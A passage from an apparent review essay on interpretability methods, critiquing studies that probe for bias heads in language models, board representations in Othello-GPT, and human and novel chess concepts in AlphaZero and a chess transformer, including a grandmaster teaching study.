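Natarajan and colleagues also found that the choice of instruction prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their probes worked. Prompts had a similar influence in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, November 2026), which examined a method for finding the attention heads responsible for social bias. (Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens.) The method asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and labels a response "unfair" if the model picks a group and "fair" if it declines. It then scores each head's contribution to each kind of response and removes the heads that score highly only for unfair responses.

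Alam suspected that the scores reflected response length, since naming a group takes fewer words than declining to. Alam repeated the calculation for long and short responses, with no fairness labels. The resulting head scores correlated with the bias scores at −0.950 in one model and −0.768 in another. Four further checks also supported this explanation.

All of this evidence was correlational, so Alam ran an experiment that changed the length directly. It used the same heads and 60 questions, but added prompts that asked for a long explanation or one short sentence. This produced the missing combinations, long unfair responses and short fair ones. Across all the prompts, the heads' score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within each prompt, the picture was different:

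| Prompt | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Think step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Explain in detail | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Alam predicted that length would best explain the score, and reports that the prediction failed. Alam treats the last row as decisive because length explained only 1% of the variance there. This seems too strong, since those responses averaged ten tokens and their lengths could not vary much. The differences between prompts are better evidence. The prompts with the shortest responses (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) both raised the score, while the request for a detailed explanation (about 165) lowered it. A simple measure of length would not produce this pattern. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance in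 the score.

The last column doesn't support the name "bias heads" either. A response counts as unfair only if it names one of the groups, and short refusals rarely name any. Among the one-sentence responses, the "unfair" label matched the presence of a group word in 59 of 60 cases, so the heads might respond to words like "men" and "women" rather than to bias.

Removing the supposed bias heads did not make the models fairer. In one test the unfairness rate appeared to fall by 0.127, but 31% of the responses had become impossible to classify. To check that the experiment could detect an effect, Alam also removed the heads that scored highly only for fair responses. Across the two models, this turned 21 fair responses into unfair ones and no unfair responses into fair ones. Alam used only 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, so a larger search might find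 better ones. But changing the prompt had a much bigger effect than removing any of the heads. Without the instruction to play a character, one model's unfairness rate fell from 0.967 to 0.180.

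## Human board concepts in Othello and chess networks

Board games are useful for testing whether a network has a human concept or only a pattern that goes with it, because researchers can calculate the right answer for every position, such as whether a square is empty. People can disagree about less clear-cut concepts, such as whether a response is unfair.

### A model that sees only lists of moves

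In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the model learned to predict the next square. The lists don't include the discs' colours, which discs each move flips, or any description of a board.

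The Othello model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the top prediction of a model trained without any games that open at C5 was still illegal just 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

To test whether the model tracked the board, the team trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe, which could only weigh and add up the activations, misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained model. The best nonlinear probe, a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained model.

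The team then tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported a changed board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they compared these with the model's top eight predictions and counted the mismatches. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 mismatches, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game (0.06 compared with 2.59). A random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of such a board, so this is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board.

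Editing one layer was not enough, however. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour, so they had to repeat the edit at each later layer.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, returned to linear probes but replaced the colour labels, labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the colour labels.

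To see why the colour labels failed, suppose the model has two activations for a square with a disc on it. The first is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Owner activation | Turn activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
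| Black | White | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant, and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. In the two rows with a black disc, the activations are opposites, so adding the two results cancels the weighted parts and leaves twice the constant. Both results can therefore be positive only if the constant is positive. Likewise, the results for the two rows with a white disc can both be negative only if the constant is negative. The constant can't be both, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two activations, which gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A linear probe for "mine" needs only the first activation.

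The colour probes still got 75% because some squares are easy. A square is empty if it isn't in the list of moves, and many discs keep the colour they started with. Garg calculated that one can work out 80% of squares from who placed each disc, without flipping any. The linear colour probe got 74% when Garg repeated the test. When squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, one could work out 81% without flips, and the probe got 99%. So only the second probe's score was evidence that the model keeps track of captures.

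The model predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. If discs are classed as "mine" and "yours", one rule about trapping them covers every turn, while black and white, the obvious categories for someone watching a game, would require two. Nanda's team also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

This is the reverse of most labeling mistakes, because a reasonable choice of human words made the model's simple, accurate representation of the board look complicated. If Li's team had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board. The better labels didn't name a new concept, though, since every Othello player knows which discs are theirs.

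The new probes also made the interventions simpler. Nanda's team changed who owned a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 mismatches. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left an average of 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels work even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

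### Rules of thumb

Finding the board inside the model doesn't show how the model computes it, or whether the model always relies on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the model updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the full board, and more often so towards the end. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't use the full board may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with an average of 0.11 mismatches, so the model seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

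The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the model works out the state of the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 now belongs to that player. This is often true, but it can fail if the move captured discs only in other directions. The post couldn't rule out that the model also has a single general method.

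One commenter replied that a large collection of local rules may be close to the best that this kind of network can do. That seems right, because a person would replay the game one move at a time, but a game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to process each move in its own layer. The post is also mostly about how the model computes the board. Even if the model uses rough rules to compute it, the result still counts as a board representation as long as it is accurate and the model uses it.

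*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 report that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT (presumably three states for each of the 60 squares that start empty). The SAEs must have missed most of the board, because linear probes can read nearly every square and interventions show that the model uses the information the probes read. This is one of the few cases where researchers know what an SAE ought to find in a model they didn't build by hand. Later SAEs have done better, and Cao's team decoded the board from theirs.

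Some SAE studies also name features after strategic ideas. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), for example, reports features for "tile stability" in an Othello model. A disc is stable if the opponent can no longer flip it. Discs in the corners are always stable, so a feature that responded only to occupied corners could easily be given the same name. Testing the feature on stable discs elsewhere on the board would show whether it responds to stability or only to corners.

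### Does the model treat the same board as the same?

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether Othello-GPT allows the same moves after each such sequence. They took two openings that lead to the same board, sampled 30 continuations from the model after one opening, and checked whether it also gave each move in them a probability above 1% after the other opening. A single exception counted as a failure.

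Li's main model passed the test for 98% of boards, but a version that Li's team trained on human championship games passed for almost none. In another test, Vafa's team replaced a random 10% of each model's moves with other legal moves. The main model still completed 97% of its games legally, while the championship model completed 5%.

The championship model differs too much from the main one to stand in for it. The main model was trained on 20 million random games, and the championship model on about 112,000 games played by people trying to win. Random moves therefore soon lead to positions unlike any in the championship model's training data. Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests made the two models look similar, but Li's results had already shown a difference. The championship model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified about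 9.4% of board squares. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board is about the model trained on random games, and it doesn't automatically apply to another model with the same design.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a model "sound" only if it chooses a legal move after every possible legal sequence. Li's main model chooses an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, so it isn't sound. But an accurate representation of the board could still explain the legal moves it chooses in the other 9,999.

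### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) posed the most serious challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reasoning that a network with a real model of the board should use it when learning something new. They trained several kinds of network on Othello games, then gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained each network a little further on a small sample of labelled games and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of random labels.

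If a network relies on the board, its predictions should agree for two games that reach the same board, and it should be able to tell different boards apart. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. These are the results for the transformer, the type of network that Othello-GPT is:

| | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
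| No Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning Othello did not change the first score but lowered the second. The four other kinds of network improved on the first score but also got worse at telling boards apart.

Vafa's team then looked for what the networks relied on instead, and found that they tended to make similar predictions for boards that allowed exactly the same moves, even if several discs differed. Networks that the team trained to write out the whole board often got discs wrong without changing the legal moves. The team concludes that a network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

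This doesn't contradict Nanda's result. Editing the board shows that the model uses it to choose moves, but not that further training will build on it. The random labels are also a severe test. A network that represents each square separately will naturally give similar predictions for two boards that differ by one disc, while random labels treat them as having nothing in common. On more sensible tasks, such as saying whether black or white has more discs, the networks that had scored better with random labels also tended to do better, so the scores do measure something useful. (It isn't clear how well these networks had learned the game. The paper says in one place that their top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, and in another that it was nearly 100%.)

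Other papers defend the original claim or a narrower version of it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language model on Othello and reports evidence it describes as more direct that they learn the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that a network can have both a world model and brittle rules of thumb, so the world model would explain only part of its behaviour. This account fits the evidence on Othello-GPT better than the view that the network has only one or the other.

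The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts this if "understanding" means using a representation within the game, but warns against inferring an ability to learn new distinctions. Vafa's experiment tested something like that ability, and the networks did poorly.

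Most recently, Cao and colleagues tested whether the activations also reflect the rules. They trained linear probes that could tell legal from illegal moves and distinguish illegal moves onto an occupied square, those that capture nothing, and those that only the opponent could have made. They also tried detecting illegal moves without labels, by measuring how much the activations changed from one move to the next. The change tended to be smaller than usual after an illegal move. This method had an AUROC of about 0.68, or 0.75 with the best of eight kinds of SAE. The scores for legal and illegal moves overlapped a good deal, and nobody has yet shown that the model uses this signal.

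### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Unlike Othello-GPT, it gets the board as input, so finding the board inside it would prove nothing. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked instead for ideas that people use to judge a position. (One of the authors was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.)

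"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines each concept as a calculation a program can run on any position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of the more complicated ones, such as king safety and mobility, came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for them. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, for concepts such as forks and pins. They then trained linear probes for these concepts at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers and at many points during its training, using positions from 100,000 human games.

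The black-and-white problem hardly arose with AlphaZero, because its designers always presented the board to the network from the perspective of the player to move, and the main concepts compare that player with the opponent.

A layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe might be able to predict almost anything from them. McGrath's team therefore trained the same kind of probe to predict random numbers. They also trained probes directly on the network's input as a baseline, like Garg's. A probe on the input can detect whether a player has both bishops, for example, by counting bishops on light and dark squares. But many concepts were easier to predict from the internal layers than from the input, which is good evidence that the network computes something related to them.

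It is weaker evidence that the concepts are named correctly. If a network tracked only how many pieces each side has, a probe for mobility would still get some positions right, because a player with an extra queen usually has more moves available. Neither control rules this out. A better test would use positions where the pieces are equal and only mobility differs. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that the network's knowledge doesn't completely match the human concepts.

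Researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions from human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, meaning the value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only much later. Many people learn chess in roughly this order, but the result is still a correlation. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) claims to have found chess concepts that were new to people, which required a method that didn't start from a list of known ones.

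### Separating concepts from memorized openings

Ordinary chess games all start from the same position, and strong players follow well-known openings, so it is hard to tell a concept from the patterns that usually come with it. For example, knight outposts, in which a pawn protects a knight deep in the opponent's territory, often arise from the same few openings with the same pawns around them. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing those pawns without detecting outposts.

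Chess960 is a version of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps the rules. This removes the familiar openings, but knights can still have outposts. If a probe trained on ordinary chess also works in Chess960, it probably isn't relying on memorized openings.

In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used this test on a transformer with 270 million weights. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but is closer to an amateur at Chess960. For ordinary chess, they used an existing collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by concept. For Chess960, they had strong players choose and label 240 new positions, 40 for each of six concepts. These are the accuracies of their best type of probe, in per cent:

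| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
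| Average | 82.1 | 73.9 | 72.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20%, but most of the drops in its results are smaller, with only four of the 18 reaching ten percentage points. Across six concepts and three types of probe, they range from 1.5 to 11.7 points and average 7.6. Accuracy fell in every case, so the drop is probably real, but 40 positions are too few to measure it for a single concept. An accuracy of 75% on 40 positions has a margin of error of about ±13 points.

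The last column of the table gives reason to doubt Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the model relies on memorized patterns and doesn't really understand the concepts. If the model has the concepts and the original probes had learned to recognize ordinary openings, training new probes on Chess960 should have fixed the problem. Instead, the new probes did slightly worse on average. The model may not represent these concepts well in unfamiliar positions, but the new probes also had far fewer examples to learn from, and the Chess960 positions may be harder to classify. The Serbian sentences in two alphabets were a cleaner test because only the spelling changed, whereas here both the positions and the people who labelled them changed. Probes trained on the raw board, like McGrath's, would have helped show how much of the drop came from the positions themselves.

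The probes also did worse in later layers. The study tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. In layers 2 and 5, the best type of probe was right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts, but accuracy was typically only 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a shift from human concepts to "alien" ones.

A simpler possibility is that some probes detect only the candidate move. The model's input includes this move after the position, and the best probes read the activations at the token where the model estimates the move's probability. Several of the concepts are about particular kinds of move, so a probe for "advancing the f, g or h pawns" could do well by detecting that the move is one by the g pawn. That should be easiest in the early layers, before the network has combined the move with the rest of the input. Changing the move while keeping the position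 the same would show whether this happens.

Even if the probes do detect the concepts in early layers, their failure at layer 15 doesn't show that the model has switched to alien concepts. The model may have finished using the information by then, or may hold it in a form that these labels and probes don't fit. Linear probes for black and white failed at every layer of Othello-GPT, even though the model did represent the board.

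## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters who studied them

Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues can find only chess concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, has bolder wording and more detail about the puzzles.

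The team defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge", which in practice means a direction in AlphaZero's activations that another player, human or machine, can learn to apply to new positions. They use "superhuman knowledge" for both ideas that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with ideas that people already have. A discovery could therefore meet their definition even if it is only a new use of a known concept.

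### From a better line of play to a direction

AlphaZero chooses its moves in two stages. Its network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. A search program then uses these numbers to explore sequences of moves, known as lines, and picks the most promising line.

To find positions that involve advanced ideas, the team had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They compared the final network with a slightly weaker one from late in training, which was already better than any human player, and kept the 3,974 positions where the two chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line AlphaZero's search chose with others it rated clearly worse. They then looked for a direction along which the chosen line scores higher than the others after every move.

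Suppose that a layer has only three activations, and that we compare two lines after each of two moves:

| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| After the second move | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The direction (1, 0, 0) works, because its dot products with the two differences are 1 and 2. The direction (1, 1, 0) also works, with dot products of 1 and 1. The method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which is (1, 0, 0). This tends to produce a sparse vector, one with many weights of zero, and is meant to leave out irrelevant information. In symbols, the method finds the vector *v* that minimises

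|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + |*v*₃| + …

subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ after every move, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations in the preferred line and the worse one. (As printed, the rule would always choose a vector of zeros, so the software presumably requires some minimum difference. I used 1 in the example.) For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

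Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off later, which makes the rule harder to satisfy. But a position still gives only a few dozen comparisons, far fewer than the activations in a layer, so the method should find a suitable vector for almost any position. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and they acknowledge that many of their vectors may represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position.

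The researchers first tested the method on known concepts. In layer 19, the vectors ranked new examples correctly 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the Stockfish chess engine. When the researchers strengthened the vectors for strategic themes inside the network, it solved more puzzles on those themes. This intervention is good evidence that the method can find directions that matter to AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't show whether any particular new vector does.

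### Teaching another network

To remove vectors that apply to only one position, the team kept only those they could teach to another network. For each vector, they searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for other positions in which the preferred line scored higher along that vector, and called these prototypes. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

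A weaker player should benefit from studying almost any of AlphaZero's moves, so the team trained other students on positions chosen without regard to the concept, as a baseline. They chose these positions using a random vector, according to an appendix to the preprint. The students trained on prototypes learned much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero at least 10,000 steps of ordinary training.

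However, the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on randomly chosen positions. The prototypes seem to have been better training material in general, so part of their advantage may have been unrelated to the concept. A stricter test would measure how much larger the advantage was on the concept's positions than on random ones.

This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. The paper attributes that figure to the rule for choosing a student, so the stage may have removed many vectors because every available student already played those positions too well. If so, the figure is weaker evidence that the concepts are hard to teach than it seems.

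### What the novelty score compares

To determine which of the remaining concepts were new to people, the team took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, ran both sets through AlphaZero's network, and calculated the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build all the activations in a set. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

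| Source of the positions | Rank of the input | Rank in layer 19 | Rank in layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |

Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough indication of the number of concepts. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games have 412 more dimensions than human games, a difference of about 5%. The researchers take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human play, so they searched for new concepts in these two layers.

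The higher rank means that some directions in AlphaZero's sample are missing from the human one. But those directions needn't be concepts, and another sample of human games might contain some of them. It would help to know how much the rank varies between two samples of grandmaster games. The team argues that AlphaZero's positions aren't simply more varied, because the ranks of the inputs are almost equal. This argument seems weak to me, because the input rank mostly reflects which pieces can stand on which squares, and two collections could have similar input ranks even if one contained much stranger combinations of pieces.

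The next step was to score each concept. The team found the main directions in each set of activations and tried to rebuild the concept's vector from the first *k* of them. The novelty score is the error using the human directions minus the error using AlphaZero's:

novelty = min ‖*v* − (*b*₁*h*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*h*ₖ)‖² − min ‖*v* − (*c*₁*a*₁ + … + *c*ₖ*a*ₖ)‖²

Here, *h*₁ to *h*ₖ are the directions from human games and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ the directions from AlphaZero's games. The method chooses the weights *b* and *c* to make each error as small as possible. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). With one direction from each set, the human error is 0.8² = 0.64 and AlphaZero's is 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

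The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

The novelty score compares positions that occur in games, not ideas that people hold. Every strong player knows that a pawn reaching the far end of the board can become a knight instead of a queen, but this hardly ever happens because it is rarely a good idea. If it happened more often in AlphaZero's games, a vector for it could get a positive novelty score even though players already know the idea. The filter might also reject a truly new plan if the plan combined directions that are common in human games.

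The comparison also favours AlphaZero because the team derived the vectors from positions in its games. Even a vector for a familiar idea might be easier to rebuild from those games than from human ones. One could check this by applying the same method to human games and counting how many of the resulting concepts look "novel", or by deriving vectors for known concepts from AlphaZero's games and scoring those. If many of these concepts scored as novel, a positive score would be weak evidence that a concept is new.

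Schut and colleagues defend the score as a way to avoid subjective judgements. They argue that any complex chess idea is related to some familiar one, and that any description in words will make it sound familiar because the words already have meanings. An idea could also be new in how it applies to a certain arrangement of pieces. These are good reasons not to dismiss a concept just because its description sounds ordinary, but the score still doesn't measure what grandmasters know.

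### The study with four grandmasters

The preprint thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study with McGrath, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well. The four tested 13 concepts between them, about a tenth of those the team had found, according to Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis. Each grandmaster got three or four concepts, and worked at home in three phases:

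1. In two hours, they solved four puzzles for each concept, giving a move and their reasons.
2. In one hour, they studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles.
3. In another two hours, they solved four new puzzles for each concept.

The team assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random, which is a good precaution against making the final test easier. These are the results:

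| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published paper gives the last grandmaster's final score as 7 out of 15. But it also reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16, as does the preprint's 44%.)

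All four grandmasters improved, but one accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved, and another solved only one more. The overall improvement is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 39 if we treat the puzzles as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since puzzles about the same concept, solved by the same person, are not independent.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. If the other figures are right, the standard error must be wrong, because the smallest value consistent with them is 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, with a *p*-value of at least about 0.02. A simpler test, which counts only whether each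 concept's score rose or fell, gives a *p*-value of 0.11.

The grandmasters probably chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying them, but the study is too small to show how much more often, or which concepts they learned. The published paper calls the study a "proof of concept" and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. The preprint had called it "an important first milestone in advancing the frontier of human knowledge", and the published abstract still says that the team obtained "machine-unique knowledge" and taught it to experts.

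### A concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn

For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and two of the four new ones afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it first to g5, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

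In another of the first puzzles, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn near its own king. Players usually avoid such an advance because it leaves the king less protected, and the grandmaster called it "not natural".

Of the two puzzles the grandmaster later solved, one required a bishop move that forces a black rook into a passive position, and the other required a bishop move that discourages White from advancing a pawn. The team describes the concept as improving your own pieces while restricting your opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. They accept that provoking a weak pawn move is a known idea, and suggest that the new element may be sacrificing the queen for a long-term advantage.

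But as the team explains them, the two solutions mostly involve restricting the opponent, which chess players have long called prophylaxis, and neither involves a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster could therefore have solved both puzzles without learning the part that might be new. The paper says it may not be clear what these positions have in common. This seriously weakens the claim that they share a concept, because the only other evidence for it is that the same vector selected them.

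### A concept that another test failed to confirm

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently did not learn: gaining space (control of more of the board), even if that means giving up some material. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the king's side, but missed some of the follow-up. In the third phase, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the other side of the board instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could respond by moving a rook to try to keep the extra material. According to AlphaZero's calculations, the rook is badly placed there, and White can keep advancing the pawn.

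Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster didn't learn the concept, perhaps because people give more weight to factors like king safety. The grandmaster may instead have already known the concept, as the first answer suggests, and misjudged whether it would work in the second position.

This is a problem for the other concepts too. AlphaZero's search ran up to 10,000 simulations for each puzzle, so calculation may have led it to some moves that no general idea would suggest. The team notes that some of AlphaZero's moves look risky to people because they need so much calculation. A grandmaster who misses such a move may understand the concept behind it but lack the time to check the move.

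### The concept or AlphaZero's style?

The team compared the networks it taught with networks that had studied unrelated positions, but the grandmaster study had no such control group. The grandmasters could have improved because they learned the 13 concepts, or because they learned something more general, such as to look for quiet moves, play on both sides of the board and worry less about material. Those habits would probably help a player with puzzles about any of AlphaZero's concepts.

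The study's design makes this explanation more plausible, because nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged to the same concept. They had to learn three or four unnamed concepts from a mixed set of 12 or 16 examples in an hour. It would have been much easier to notice AlphaZero's style, which all the examples shared.

The published paper responds that top players routinely search for surprising moves, so seeing a few more is less likely to change how they approach a puzzle. Schut adds in the thesis that these players are used to working with chess engines, and that learning to think more like an engine would itself be a benefit. The paper's point is reasonable, but the grandmasters had solved only 25% of the puzzles at the start, so they had plenty of room to learn AlphaZero's general preferences. Learning to think more like an engine would indeed be a benefit, but it would not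 be evidence that the grandmasters had learned a particular concept, or that the concept was new.

Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the team could have included some of one grandmaster's puzzles in another's final test. If the grandmasters had improved only on the concepts they had studied, AlphaZero's general style would be a poor explanation for their improvement. The team could also have mixed puzzles from several concepts and asked the grandmasters to sort them into groups. Success would have been good evidence that the concepts were distinct and that people could recognise them.

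The scoring is another difficulty. An answer counted as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's reasons contained no mistakes. In one position, AlphaZero chose a move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", objecting that other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. The preprint describes another puzzle as a shortcoming of the method because many other moves were reasonable. The team had kept positions in which several moves were about equally good because excluding them would have removed interesting strategic puzzles.

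The scores could also be too low. In the third phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a failure. A fairer test would use a strong engine to measure how much worse each grandmaster's move was than the best one. An improvement on that measure would show that the grandmasters had learned to play these positions better, not only to predict AlphaZero's moves.

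### Describing a new concept with old words

To understand the new concepts, the team looked for known ones that tend to appear in the same positions. The concept that the grandmaster seemed to learn was most strongly linked to space and recapture (taking back a piece or pawn after losing one). The other was most strongly linked to active rooks and, negatively, to king safety.

These links are real to some extent. When the team taught a network one concept, the network improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. But the team's map contains 29% of all possible links between concepts, so a typical concept has many links, and the strongest two are only a small part of its description.

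The familiar terms don't show whether the concepts are new. Schut compares the concepts to the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, although "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth" give some idea of it. The analogy is good, but Dutch speakers also largely agree on which evenings are *gezellig*, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters would agree on which chess positions show a given concept.

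The map could have provided better evidence. The team built it by predicting the strength of each concept from the strengths of the others. The same calculation could show how much of a new concept is left unexplained by all the known ones together. If little is left, the concept is probably a combination of familiar ideas, but if much is left, it could contain something new.

The grandmasters' comments are the most direct evidence of novelty, because grandmasters know which ideas are already familiar. They described some of the moves as "something new". But they were commenting on individual positions after seeing AlphaZero's answers, and a surprising move can come from a familiar concept. The evidence would be more convincing if experts who didn't know where the puzzles came from judged whether the idea the puzzles share was new, and searched books and old games for earlier examples.

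### Giving a concept its own word

Been Kim, who co-wrote the AlphaZero study, has also worked on a way to discuss concepts that have no name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues teach a language model a new word from examples, ask the model what the word means, and then test its answer.

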